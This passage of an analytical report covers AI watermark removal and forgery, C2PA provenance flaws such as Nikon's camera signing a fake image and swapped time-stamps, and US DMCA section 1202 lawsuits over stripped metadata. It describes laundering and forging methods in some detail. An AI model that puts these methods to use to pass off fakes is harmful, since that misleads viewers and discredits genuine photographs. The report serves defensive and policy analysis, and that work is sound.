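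Text is the hardest medium to protect. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, says that a picture contains noise people can't see, while almost any change to a sentence is noticeable. Text watermarks therefore usually work by nudging a model's choice of words, and rewording can undo them. Zhang and colleagues made random changes that pushed three such watermarks below the usual detection threshold, and GPT-4 rated the altered text only slightly worse. Omidi, Dong and Wang, in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, report completely breaking one way of scoring SynthID's text watermark. Anthropic began watermarking the text of its Claude models in August 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools*, reports that removal tools appeared within days and that one had more than 14,000 stars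 on the code-sharing site GitHub by 19 August, though stars show interest in a tool and not whether it works. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reports that many of these tools strip only metadata or hidden characters, and that one developer admitted his couldn't yet do the rewriting needed to remove the real watermark.

### What different attackers can do

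A casual user's screenshots, crops and filters will strip the C2PA manifest, but platforms can usually still detect a good watermark. Some watermarks are less robust. When Reuters tested Meta's preview detector, cropping alone defeated it more than half the time.

Someone who finds a ready-made removal tool may struggle to tell whether it works. Some of the tools that appeared in August also claim to handle marks from OpenAI and Google's Gemini, but nobody has verified most such claims. A program that only deletes metadata can seem to work if the user checks nothing else. SC Media warns of a supply-chain risk because people eager to remove a watermark may install software from strangers.

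UnMarker is a more serious option. Its code is public, and anyone who can follow instructions and rent a suitable chip can run it without understanding the mathematics. At the detection rate Kassis gave for SynthID, the detector would still catch about one picture in five. Kassis and Hengartner assumed that attackers couldn't check whether the watermark was gone, but Google has since opened its detector to everyone, so an attacker can now discard the failures. If success on each picture is independent, the detector has only about a 1% chance of catching all three of an attacker's versions of a fake.

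An expert can go further by combining attacks, adjusting them to a particular watermark or training an imitation of its detector. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026) includes an even stronger attacker, with full access to the detector. Companies can prevent that access by keeping the detector on their own servers, but this doesn't stop the other methods. StegaStamp came closest to resisting the published attacks on images, but it visibly degraded the pictures to do so. An expert can also package an attack for people who couldn't have designed it.

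Many expert attackers won't bother to remove watermarks, because they can download open-weight models and run them without any. Kassis and Hengartner assume instead that attackers can't build a good image generator and so have to use a company's watermarked one. Removal is worth the effort mainly when the company's generator makes a more convincing fake than the attacker can make without it.

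## Valid credentials on false images

Removing a watermark leaves a fake with no label, and viewers still have to decide whether to believe it. A deceiver would gain more from a fake that carries a camera maker's valid signature. In September 2025, a photographer showed that a Nikon camera would add a valid signature to a fake image.

### How a Nikon camera signed a picture it hadn't taken

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera with firmware version 2.00, released on 27 August 2025. Owners requested a digital certificate through the online service Nikon Imaging Cloud and loaded it onto the camera so it could sign their pictures. Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that photographer Adam Horshack had made his Z6III sign a picture from a camera without a certificate.

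Horshack used multiple exposure, a feature that blends two pictures into one. The Z6III lets the photographer choose a raw file (unprocessed sensor data) already on the memory card as the first picture. Horshack chose a file from the other camera and set the blend to "Light", which keeps the brighter of the two values at each point. He then took the second picture with the lens cap on. Because that picture was black, the blend showed only the picture from the other camera. The Z6III signed the result, which passed the Content Authenticity Initiative's online verification tool.

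That first picture was a photo of a screenshot. Within weeks, Horshack had converted an AI image of a pug flying an airliner into Nikon's raw format and got the camera to sign an exact digital copy, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). He didn't steal a key or break any cryptography. The camera evidently signed whatever the blending step produced, without checking that both pictures had come from its own sensor.

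A camera could close this gap by signing earlier. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes a mode on the iPhone 18 Pro that signs the pixel data at the sensor, before any processing. That should defeat Horshack's method, because a file from a memory card would have no sensor signature. But developers who discussed Apple's design pointed out that someone could still photograph a fake on a screen, and the signature would be accurate because the camera did take that picture.

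Sony's Camera Authenticity Solution checks that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image on a display. As of December 2026, the service covers still pictures but not video. No depth check can detect whether people staged the scene.

### What revocation does to honest photographs

Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported. Later that month, Nikon told users by email that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch, and that the credentials on pictures they had already taken "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

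This was the right decision, but it hurt honest photographers. A photojournalist who had signed a real picture on 30 August now had a file whose credentials Nikon no longer vouched for. She would have to prove the picture was real some other way, perhaps with the raw file or other frames from the same shoot.

Under C2PA's security guidance, revocation can apply to only some signatures, depending on their time-stamps. If a thief steals a key on 10 June, signatures time-stamped 9 June can remain valid. This couldn't help Nikon's customers, because the flaw had existed since the service opened, so no date separated the sound signatures from the suspect ones.

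Revocation also depends on the camera owner's cooperation. The suspension stopped people loading new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon Imaging Cloud. Nikon warns in its manual that such a camera will still display a revoked certificate as valid. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* says that Nikon can't simply close the security gap.

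The last safeguard is the validator, which can check whether a certificate has been revoked. The available tools didn't do this by default. When Horshack made them check, his fakes failed, and he filed a request for c2patool, a widely used tool, to run the check automatically.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates the revocation to November 2025, later than Nikon's email suggests. More than six months afterwards, Adobe's Inspect tool still rated the signature on an AI image from the Z6III as valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, rated it invalid. Neither told the user that Nikon had revoked the certificate. Stricter checks would catch the fakes but also reject genuine photos from those weeks, because both have the same kind of revoked certificate.

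C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy. Under the method it permits, a validator queries a certificate authority about one certificate at a time, so the authority may learn whose picture somebody is examining. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that validators should instead download a full list of revoked certificates, which wouldn't reveal which certificate they were checking. C2PA forbids such lists, but the researchers' argument is stronger, since a list would protect privacy and still let validators reject stolen keys.

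Nikon promised to announce on its Imaging Cloud website when the service returned. No announcement seems to have appeared, and the revocation notice is the latest entry on the page about the flaw at Nikon Rumors, a trade site. The service therefore appears to have been offline for more than a year.

### Weaknesses in the standard itself

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* comes mostly from researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. One co-author is from the NSA, and another, Neal Krawetz, had already published criticism of C2PA. The researchers examined version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and an early version of C2PA's certification scheme. They also formally modeled the core protocol to search systematically for ways an attacker could interfere with it.

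C2PA has two stated security goals, which are that a validator can detect changes to the manifest and changes to the protected parts of the file. The researchers added three goals that they consider essential. The signing tool and the validator should agree on the time-stamp, different validators should return the same result, and a change anywhere in the file should be detectable. They concluded that C2PA achieves none of the five.

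The formal model showed that someone can remove a file's time-stamp and attach another. An outside authority stamps the signature after the camera or editing program has made it, so nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp. Validators will show the new date without a warning. An honest authority stamps only the current time, so replacing the time-stamp should make a file look newer but not older. Someone could still pass off old footage of a riot as recent, at least until the signer's certificate expires.

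Another weakness is that C2PA lets tools leave some data, such as a location, out of the hash so that people can redact it later without breaking the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves out its GPS coordinates. The researchers changed the coordinates in a Pixel photo, and a C2PA-certified validator displayed the false location with no sign that anything was wrong. Viewers who see a location beside a valid signature are likely to assume that the signature covers it.

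Credentials can fail without an attack. A picture from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. According to C2PA's technical specification, validators can check manifests with trusted time-stamps "indefinitely". American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a credential that lasts a year is of little use for those records.

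The finding that C2PA meets "none of the five" goals sounds worse than the evidence warrants. Accepting revoked keys undermines every other guarantee, but only an attacker who has such a key, or a camera that will misuse one, can exploit this. The researchers defined three of the goals themselves, and they agree that the underlying cryptography is sound. A manifest from an uncompromised tool still shows whether someone has changed the protected parts of a file. The researchers' advice that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for legal evidence, journalism or financial disclosures is easier to accept.

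### C2PA's fixes and its conformance programme

C2PA doesn't seem to have published a point-by-point reply. Golaszewski and colleagues report that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification incorporate some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of the remaining concerns. C2PA (2026) promoted version 2.3 as having "stronger security", with updates to data validation and tamper detection.

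According to the specification's list of changes, a signing tool can now declare which version of the standard it followed. This should help validators agree, though the declaration is optional. The new version also clarifies how validators should handle responses about revoked certificates. But it adds exclusion ranges to another hashing method, so more tools can now leave parts of a file unprotected.

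C2PA deals with unreliable tools mainly through its conformance programme, which reviews companies' applications and publishes a list of accepted products. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares it to the schemes that certify Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices. Applicants sign a legal agreement, submit diagrams and documents, and answer questions from the programme's staff, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. The documents must explain how the product creates and stores its keys and how it resists abuse. Each product then gets one of two assurance levels, which its certificate records.

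C2PA says its certification process "guarantees interoperability across products", but Golaszewski and colleagues found certified validators that gave opposite verdicts on the same file. They say the programme relies largely on applicants' self-reports, does not examine products' behaviour or code, and sets no security requirements for validators. They studied version 0.1 of the programme, so later rules may be stricter.

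Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that Google's Pixel Camera app holds the higher level. Hanna, who works at Google, also co-chairs the task force that developed the programme. The rating mainly concerns how securely the app signs pictures, so the app can hold it even though GPS coordinates on the Pixel 10 Pro are unprotected, but few buyers will understand the distinction. A review of documents could also easily miss a flaw like Nikon's, which was in a camera feature unrelated to signing.

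The programme doesn't invalidate old credentials either. C2PA froze its earlier, temporary trust list on 1 January 2026, but content signed while the certificates on that list were valid will still count as valid under C2PA's legacy trust model.

### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

Leaving information out of a manifest may let a launderer put valid credentials on a false image without the faulty camera that Horshack needed. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an "integrity clash", in which a picture's manifest presents it as a human edit while its watermark identifies it as AI-generated. Both labels pass their own checks because C2PA validators don't look for watermarks and watermark detectors don't read manifests.

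Ordinary editing could produce this clash. Suppose someone takes a screenshot of a watermarked AI picture, which discards the picture's manifest, then adjusts the screenshot's brightness in a C2PA-enabled editor. The editor signs a new manifest that correctly records the adjustment. But the editor has no record of where the picture came from, and the standard doesn't require it to search the pixels for a watermark.

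Nemecek and colleagues wrote two manifests themselves rather than running this sequence in a commercial editor, and signed both with a certificate they had made. The honest manifest recorded that Stable Diffusion XL had created the picture and included the code for AI-made media. The misleading one recorded an edit in "PhotoEditor/2.0" and gave no source type. They say the specification permits this omission. C2PA's implementation guidance does require a source type for newly created content, but that rule doesn't cover the misleading manifest because it records only an edit.

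They then submitted one AI picture to the public Content Credentials Verify website in three forms. The site found no credentials on the version without a manifest, and identified the version with the honest manifest as AI-generated. It described the version with the misleading manifest as an edited picture and didn't mention AI. It also warned that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, but a certificate from a trusted company would remove that warning.

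For the main test, the researchers generated 500 pictures and prepared seven versions of each, 3,500 files in all. They used Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta that hides 256 bits in an image, and counted the watermark as present if the detector read more than 75% of the bits correctly.

| Version (500 files each) | Manifest | Watermark bits read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | None | 50% on average, as chance predicts |
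| Watermarked | None | At least 97% |
| Watermarked | Honest | At least 97% |
| Watermarked | Misleading | At least 97% |
| Watermarked, then compressed | Misleading | At least 97% |
| Watermarked, then cropped by 10% and resized | Misleading | At least 90% |
| Watermarked, then put through a simulated screenshot | Misleading | At least 90% |

The proposed cross-check reads both labels and flags any file that has an AI watermark and a valid manifest that doesn't mention AI. It sorted all 3,500 files correctly, including the 2,000 with misleading manifests.

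That 100% result shows that the contradiction is easy to find when the watermark is readable and the checker knows which watermark to look for. The result was almost certain, because the rules only compare two facts about each file and even the most damaged watermark was far above the detection threshold.

The test is much weaker evidence about real photographs, because it didn't include any. No file had a valid manifest and no watermark, as an honest photographer's signed picture would. Only 500 files had no watermark, and although none of them caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Even at a rate of 0.1%, about half of the pictures that the cross-check flagged would be genuine if one signed picture in 1,000 were a laundered AI image. Pixel Seal's true rate may be far lower, but this test is too small to show it.

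The researchers also didn't try to remove the watermark. If an attacker removes it before getting a misleading manifest, the cross-check will class the fake as authenticated content. Nemecek and colleagues concede that this is arguably more dangerous than the clash. An attacker can get the same result with less work by using an open-weight model that adds no watermark.

One proposal is for C2PA to require editing software to check for watermarks before it signs anything. This is a good idea because the software could record the result in the manifest, so later viewers wouldn't need a detector. But the software would need access to the detectors of every major AI company, and several companies keep theirs private or limit their use.

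### Real photographs with forged watermarks

The cross-check also assumes that only AI-generated images carry the watermark. A watermark is a pattern in the pixels, and someone who learns it may be able to add it to a real photograph. A genuine picture of a police beating would then test positive as AI-generated, giving the police a reason to dismiss it.

Yang and colleagues tested this with Tree-Ring, the watermark that leaves a similar faint ripple in every picture. They had removed the watermark by subtracting an estimate of the ripple, and they forged it by adding that estimate to clean images. They set the detector to allow 1% false positives and used 100 images for each test. The detector classified the clean images correctly before the forgery but misclassified every one as watermarked afterwards.

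An estimate from just five watermarked pictures was enough. Such a small sample leaves more remnants of the pictures in the estimate, so a forger who wanted a clean result would need more pictures. The 1% false positive rate offered no protection, because it measures how often the detector wrongly flags pictures that nobody has tampered with. A fact-checker who knows only that rate could be very confident in a forged result.

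The experiment tested one academic watermark with a fixed pattern. Watermarks that adapt to each picture, as SynthID does, should be harder to copy. But an attacker may not need to forge a watermark, because retouching a real photograph in ChatGPT can add a genuine one.

An attacker who adds an AI watermark to a real photograph changes its pixels, so the photographer's original manifest would no longer match the copy. The attacker could strip that manifest and export the copy from an editor that signs a new one. The cross-check would find an AI watermark and a manifest that doesn't mention AI, and would class the real photograph as what Nemecek and colleagues call an "authenticated fake". A platform that adopts the check should therefore tell viewers that the two labels disagree, not that the picture is false.

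A photographer who kept the signed original could answer the accusation by producing it, since it would have no watermark and an earlier timestamp. But a bystander who filmed the same event on an ordinary phone probably wouldn't have a signed original.

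## American lawsuits over stripped copyright information

A photographer who has kept a signed original can prove that a picture is hers, but she may also want to stop people removing her name from copies. American law has forbidden some kinds of removal since 1998. Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects copyright management information (CMI), which includes the names, notices and licence terms that people attach to creative works. Congress wrote section 1202 to fight piracy, but several new AI laws also ban removing metadata, and American courts have spent more than 25 years working out what such a ban requires.

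Few people sued under section 1202 at first. Crusey estimates in *Section 1202(b) and AI* that courts wrote opinions in 196 suits over removed copyright management information (CMI) before 2015, but at least 330 opinions cited the ban on removing CMI between 2020 and 2024. Suits against AI developers account for part of the increase.

### What a photographer has to prove

Suppose a news site copies a photojournalist's picture and deletes her name. To win under section 1202(b), she has to prove three things:

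1. The picture carried CMI.
2. The publisher intentionally removed or altered the CMI, or distributed the picture knowing that somebody had done so without permission.
3. The publisher knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that this would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" copyright infringement.

Lawyers call the last two requirements "double scienter", from the Latin for "knowingly". The publisher must know that the label was removed or altered without permission, and have reason to know that this will aid or conceal infringement. A separate rule, section 1202(a), bans false CMI, such as another photographer's name on the picture, but only when the person responsible knows it is false and intends to aid or conceal infringement.

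Copyright management information (CMI) includes a work's title, the names of its author and copyright owner, the terms for using it, and any numbers, symbols or links that lead to such information. It doesn't have to be visible on the picture, and courts accept that it can be stored in IPTC fields or in EXIF data, the camera's automatic record of its settings and sometimes its location.

A court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation, and the photographer doesn't have to show how much money she lost. She doesn't need to register her copyright first, as she would for an ordinary infringement suit. Bersh (2026), in *Beyond Infringement*, argues that such features make section 1202 broader than copyright and expose AI companies to enormous claims. A million violations would cost at least $2.5 billion, and some of the suits against AI developers concern millions of works.

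### Stevens v. CoreLogic

Robert Stevens and Steven Vandel photographed houses for estate agents. They kept the copyright and licensed the pictures to the agents, who uploaded them to property databases that ran on CoreLogic's software. The software made a smaller copy of each picture and deleted the original. CoreLogic had built the software partly from standard blocks of code that couldn't read or write EXIF data, so the copies lost any EXIF data the originals contained.

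The photographers sued in May 2014. Within a few months, CoreLogic had changed its software to copy the EXIF data across, although testing and installing the new version took several months more. The photographers said that the software still removed IPTC data. They lost the case years later, but the change had given them part of what they wanted and shown that CoreLogic could preserve at least some metadata when it had a reason to.

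In *Stevens v. Corelogic, Inc.* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other states, upheld a pretrial judgment for CoreLogic. The photographers who sued failed to meet the third requirement. They argued that metadata is one way to identify an infringing copy, so removing it lets people use a picture undetected. But they had no evidence that this had ever happened, and neither had used metadata to track down an infringer.

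Weintraub's *Ninth Circuit Rejects “General Possibility” of Infringement Theory* (2018), a law firm article, explains that the court requires a photographer to offer positive evidence, such as a "pattern of conduct" or "modus operandi", that the defendant could foresee the probable effect of its actions. It isn't enough to argue that infringement becomes easier whenever metadata is removed. The Ninth Circuit found no evidence that CoreLogic knew its software created even a substantial risk of aiding infringement.

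This reading fits the statute, which covers removal that "will" aid infringement, not removal that might. But it is hard for photographers to satisfy, because the missing name helps hide the infringements they need to find. A risk that is tiny for each picture can also be a near certainty for a company that strips many. Suppose, for illustration, that missing metadata leads to infringement of one photograph in 10,000. A company that strips a million photographs would expect to aid about 100 infringements, though it couldn't identify any of them in advance.

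Stevens and Vandel had no such figures, so the court didn't have to decide whether statistics could prove knowledge. Later in 2018, it amended its opinion to make clear that a defendant who had "reasonable grounds to be aware" of the probable effect could also be liable. Under that wording, a photographer with better data might be able to prove a claim.

### Mango v. BuzzFeed

Gregory Mango, a freelance photographer, had much better evidence. In January 2017, the New York Post licensed his picture of a man at the centre of a discrimination lawsuit and printed Mango's name beneath it. Almost three months later, a BuzzFeed journalist downloaded the picture from the Post's website and used it without permission, crediting the man's law firm instead of Mango.

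BuzzFeed admitted copyright infringement but fought the CMI claim. The journalist said one of the lawyers had advised him to use the picture. The trial judge didn't believe him, noting that he had written more than 1,000 articles for BuzzFeed and knew he needed permission to use photographs. The judge awarded Mango $3,750 for the infringement and $5,000 for the altered credit.

On appeal, BuzzFeed cited *Stevens* and argued that Mango hadn't shown that BuzzFeed knew of any likely infringement by others. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held in *Mango v. Buzzfeed, Inc* (2020) that Mango didn't need to show this. The false credit made it look as though BuzzFeed had permission, so it concealed BuzzFeed's own infringement. Stevens and Vandel, by contrast, had never accused CoreLogic of infringing their copyright, so they had to rely on possible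 infringement by others.

Mango could identify the person who had replaced the credit with a false name. Victims of automatic stripping rarely have evidence like this. Even for Mango, the suit made financial sense only because the judge ordered BuzzFeed to pay $65,132.50 of his legal fees, more than seven times the total damages.

### A platform that strips everything

The Second Circuit considered automatic stripping in February 2026. Shutterstock, an online marketplace for pictures and video, adds about 200,000 images a day. Before its reviewers look at an image, its software deletes all the metadata and lets the uploader supply a new title, description and keywords. Three users had uploaded 337 photographs by Elliot McGucken without his permission. Shutterstock licensed 165 of them to customers, for $2,131.60 in total.

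In the Second Circuit's *McGucken v. Shutterstock, Inc.* (2026), the photographer McGucken lost his claims over copyright management information (CMI). Shutterstock conceded that it knew its software removed CMI from every image, but said it did so mainly to avoid computer viruses and to keep people's personal information from spreading. McGucken couldn't refute this. He had no evidence that Shutterstock knew the removal of his CMI was unauthorised, or had reason to know that it would aid infringement.

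McGucken also complained that Shutterstock had put its own name on his pictures as a visible watermark. The court rejected that claim for lack of evidence about intent, and left open whether such a watermark could ever be false copyright management information. It sent his ordinary copyright claims back to the lower court, so he may still recover money for the unauthorised licences.

The potential damages help explain why judges might be cautious. If Shutterstock had violated section 1202 once for each of McGucken's 337 photographs, it would have owed at least $842,500, nearly 400 times what the pictures earned. If every image it takes in counted as a violation, the minimum would be $500 million a day. Congress is unlikely to have intended such penalties for stripping metadata as a routine precaution against viruses.

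Still, the outcomes of *Mango* and *McGucken* are strange together. Replacing one credit cost a journalist's employer more than $70,000 in *Mango*, while the company in *McGucken* deletes metadata from every file it receives and owed nothing for doing so. The more indiscriminately a company strips metadata, the more easily it can show that it had no particular photographer or infringement in mind.

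American law protects platforms from many claims over their users' infringements, but only if they don't interfere with "standard technical measures" that copyright owners use to identify or protect their works. McGucken also argued that metadata is such a measure, which would mean that a platform that stripped it could lose this protection. Goldman (2026), in *Pre-Publication Content Moderation Can Disqualify Services from the DMCA 512(c) Safe Harbor*, reads the decision as confirming that metadata doesn't qualify, and adds that nothing else does either. The definition requires broad agreement between copyright owners and online services, among other conditions. C2PA might one day meet it, since publishers and platforms are developing that standard together, but no court has recognised C2PA as a standard technical measure.

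German courts have been more receptive to such claims. In 2016, a photographer won a ruling in Hamburg against Facebook for removing IPTC data from his pictures. German and American law on this point both derive from 1996 treaties and have similar wording, but that wording allows different results. The ruling seems to have had little effect on the industry, since large platforms were still discarding most marks ten years later.

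### Publishers against OpenAI

Authors, programmers and publishers have since brought section 1202 claims against AI developers. Many of these claims concern training data. A developer that collects news articles to train a chatbot may keep the text and discard the byline and copyright notice. Publishers who haven't registered their articles can't easily sue for infringement, but they can still bring a section 1202 claim.

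Two such suits against OpenAI came before different judges in the same New York courthouse, with different results. Raw Story and AlterNet, two news sites, sued in February 2024. Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed their case that November for lack of standing, meaning they hadn't shown the concrete injury a federal court requires. They couldn't show that OpenAI had distributed their articles without the bylines, and she thought it unlikely that ChatGPT would reproduce any particular article. She thought the publishers' main complaint was that OpenAI had used their work without paying.

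Judge Jed Rakoff let a similar claim by The Intercept go ahead. The news site accused OpenAI of using programs that extract the main text of a web page and leave out the author's name and copyright notice. Rakoff compared the injury to copyright infringement, which interferes with an owner's rights even if the public never sees the copy. He dismissed the site's other claims, including all those against Microsoft.

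McMahon's objection would be a serious problem for anyone who sued over a missing AI label. A viewer might be able to show an injury if they were deceived by a deepfake whose label had been stripped, but probably not if they merely objected to the stripping. Rakoff's comparison wouldn't help in either case, because the viewer owns no rights in the picture.

### Doe v. GitHub

In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers sued over the output of Copilot, an AI coding tool, as well as the code used to train it. They had published code on GitHub, a site owned by Microsoft, under licences that let others reuse it if they kept the author's name and copyright notice. Copilot, which learned from this code, sometimes produced passages that the programmers called "essentially verbatim" copies of their work, without the notices.

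The trial judge in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* dismissed the programmers' claim because he thought that section 1202(b) applied only to identical copies. Other judges in the same district had disagreed, so he allowed an early appeal. The Ninth Circuit ruled on 16 September 2026 that the programmers had standing because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury, but it rejected the claim itself. The court reasoned that Copilot writes a new work that never had copyright management information, rather than removing that information from an existing copy.

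CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), by a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting GitHub's side, stresses the limits of the ruling. AI-generated code can still infringe copyright, and a strong resemblance between two works can still be circumstantial evidence that somebody removed CMI. A near-identical copy isn't enough without facts that show removal, but a claim doesn't automatically fail because the copy is only similar. The court therefore didn't simply adopt the trial judge's test.

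The programmers also argued that the defendants removed CMI while preparing the training data. The Ninth Circuit refused to consider this argument because the programmers had not preserved it, so other plaintiffs can still raise it.

The distinction between removing a label and making a new work without one also matters for images. If a generator produces a picture that closely resembles a photojournalist's, her name is missing, but under this reasoning nobody has necessarily removed it. Someone who runs her actual photograph through a diffusion model to scrub its watermark has a weaker defence, because they start with a marked copy and end with an unmarked one. They could still argue that the model generated a new picture. A labelling law can avoid that argument by covering any process meant to produce an unmarked version, however the software works.

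### Two cases against Meta

Richard Kadrey and other authors accused Meta of removing copyright notices from books before using them to train its Llama models. Unlike the photographers in *Stevens*, they could point to a plausible motive for the removal. In March 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria let the claim proceed because Meta might have removed the notices to stop Llama from reproducing them and revealing which books it was trained on.

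The claim failed three months later for a different reason. Chhabria ruled that, on the evidence before him, Meta's training was fair use, an exception that lets people use copyrighted works without permission for certain purposes. He then held that fair use defeated the CMI claim too, because if Meta's use of the books wasn't infringement, removing the notices couldn't have concealed any. In the fair-use ruling, he said that these authors had made the wrong arguments and that he wasn't declaring Meta's training lawful in general.

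Bersh contrasts this with *Murphy v. Millennium Radio*, in which a federal court in New Jersey held in 2015 that fair use doesn't rule out a CMI claim, because a defendant could still have intended to aid infringement. Chhabria's approach is more convincing when the only suspected infringement is the defendant's own, since a defendant can't knowingly conceal infringement that doesn't exist. The New Jersey view makes more sense when other people may copy the stripped work. For example, a magazine's use of a photograph might be fair, but its readers might sell the uncredited image on T-shirts.

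In 2026, another district court dismissed a claim against Meta by Austin Beaulier, who publishes his 3D models online under licences that allow reuse on certain conditions. He had tagged the models "NoAI", a machine-readable instruction not to use them for AI training. He said Meta downloaded them anyway and converted them into a format suitable for training, which deleted the tag, his name and the licence terms.

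*Beaulier v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a summary by the law firm Loeb, explains that the court accepted most of Beaulier's removal claim, including that the tag and licence data were copyright management information and that Meta had reason to know it was removing them. But he hadn't plausibly alleged that the removal was intentional. Meta had converted the files to make them usable, and the loss of metadata was a side effect of a process it applied to every file. His distribution claim also failed, because using the models inside the company didn't distribute them to the public.

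The court allowed Beaulier to file a revised complaint. If he can show that Meta could easily have kept the licence data during conversion and chose not to, the loss will look less like an accident. For now, the ruling draws a fine distinction between knowing that a process deletes labels and intending to delete them. Almost every platform that resizes pictures could argue that it did not intend the deletion.

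Bersh, writing before the *GitHub* decision, argues that courts have applied the intent requirement too loosely for it to limit liability. That is hard to reconcile with *Stevens*, *McGucken* and *Beaulier*, where the defendants all won on knowledge or intent. Her concern about the size of potential damages is more persuasive, because a small chance of a billion-dollar judgment can lead a company to settle a weak claim.

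### Whether an "AI-made" label counts

Section 1202 may not protect an "AI-made" label. The statute's list of copyright management information covers who made a work, who owns it and how people may use it, but not whether a human or a machine made it.

The best recent guide is *Emmerich Newspapers, Incorporated v. Particle Media, Incorporated*, decided in August 2026 by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A newspaper publisher argued that its articles' web addresses were CMI because they contained the newspaper's name and words from the headline. The court declined to rule this out but indicated that it would be hard to prove. CMI must be "conveyed" with a work, and the court took this to depend on what the recipient would understand. People use a web address to find an article and don't normally read it as a notice of who owns the copyright.

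The decision wasn't about AI labels, but its test is easy to apply to them. A viewer who reads "AI-generated" learns nothing about who owns the picture or how they may use it. If anything, the label suggests that nobody owns it. Other information in the same file could still qualify:

| Item attached to a picture | Closest category of CMI | Would it probably count? |
|---|---|---|
| Photographer's name in a C2PA manifest | Author | Yes |
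| "NoAI" tag | Terms of use | Yes, if other courts follow *Beaulier* |
| Watermark identifier that leads to a manifest with the author's name | Number or link that refers to CMI | Possibly |
| Name of the AI generator | Author or owner | No, unless its maker has a claim to either title |
| IPTC code for AI-made media | None | No |
| Watermark that shows only that AI made the picture | None | No |

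The third row depends on details. The Fifth Circuit thought a link could count if it was stable and led to a page that displayed CMI. An online manifest repository might meet those conditions, but a watermark that only its maker can detect conveys almost nothing to the public.

A lawyer could argue for a broader reading of the statute. It also covers "other information identifying the work", and a manifest's hash identifies a file precisely. A court might also treat the whole manifest as CMI if it includes an author's name, so stripping it would remove the AI label and the protected information together. The head of the US Copyright Office can also add categories of CMI by regulation, without Congress having to change the list.

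Even a new category wouldn't solve the problem with copyright. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. The Copyright Office believes that writing a prompt generally isn't enough to make someone the author of the resulting picture, though people can own what they add through editing or arrangement. Copying a wholly AI-made picture therefore infringes no copyright in that picture, so removing its label can't aid or conceal such an infringement.

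Bersh points out that section 1202 doesn't explicitly require the work to be copyrightable. This is of limited help to a claimant, because the third requirement still refers to infringement. A claim might survive if an AI picture copied somebody's protected photograph and a missing label helped to hide the copying. Such a case would be unusual, and most political deepfakes wouldn't fit it.

A more basic obstacle is that section 1202 forbids removal only "without the authority of the copyright owner". BuzzFeed took Mango's name off his picture against his wishes. But someone who generates a fake picture of a flood and strips the label is usually removing it from their own file, and if they own any copyright in the picture, they have authorised the removal themselves. The label would have helped viewers, but the section does not require their consent to remove it.

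The rule against false CMI has a similar gap. A forger who puts a real photojournalist's name on a fake picture has supplied false information about its author, but intending to deceive the public doesn't break the rule unless the forger also intends to aid copyright infringement. Section 1202 therefore helps a photojournalist whose credentials someone strips more than it helps a viewer who wants to know whether a picture is synthetic.

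### What carries over to labelling laws

New labelling laws don't have to copy the requirement to show a link to infringement, which defeated the photographers in *Stevens* and the authors in *Kadrey*. California's ban, for example, will apply to large platforms that "knowingly" strip provenance data. Shutterstock admitted it knew its software deleted metadata from every image. That did not help McGucken, but a similar admission could be decisive under a law that requires only that a company knew it was stripping labels.

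A platform could still argue that it knew its software deleted metadata in general, but not that any particular upload contained an AI label. Legislators can address this defense in advance by stating in the law that a company knows what its automated systems routinely do. Without such a provision, outside evidence will matter more. After journalists have published a test in which a platform stripped valid credentials, its managers can't credibly claim to be unaware of the problem. A formal notice from a regulator would leave even less doubt.

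A law that covered only labels removed "intentionally" would be riskier, because it might miss most stripping, which is a side effect of resizing and compression. Under the reasoning in *Beaulier*, a company can have reason to know that its process deletes labels and still not delete them intentionally.

Requiring platforms to carry labels over to new copies, as well as forbidding them to remove labels, would also help. CoreLogic's software made a new, smaller file and never wrote the old metadata into it. A lawyer could describe that as removing information or as failing to add it. Defendants have more reason to prefer the second description after *GitHub*, though that case concerned newly written code, not resized copies. A duty to preserve labels would apply under either description.

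Such a duty needs exceptions. Section 1202 gives broadcasters limited protection when keeping CMI would be technically infeasible or cause them undue financial hardship, and a labelling law could have a similar exception. But CoreLogic's quick repair shows why companies should have to prove they need it. Any exception for privacy should cover particular fields rather than the whole record. Shutterstock defended the removal of all metadata partly on privacy grounds, and nobody asked the court to consider each field separately.

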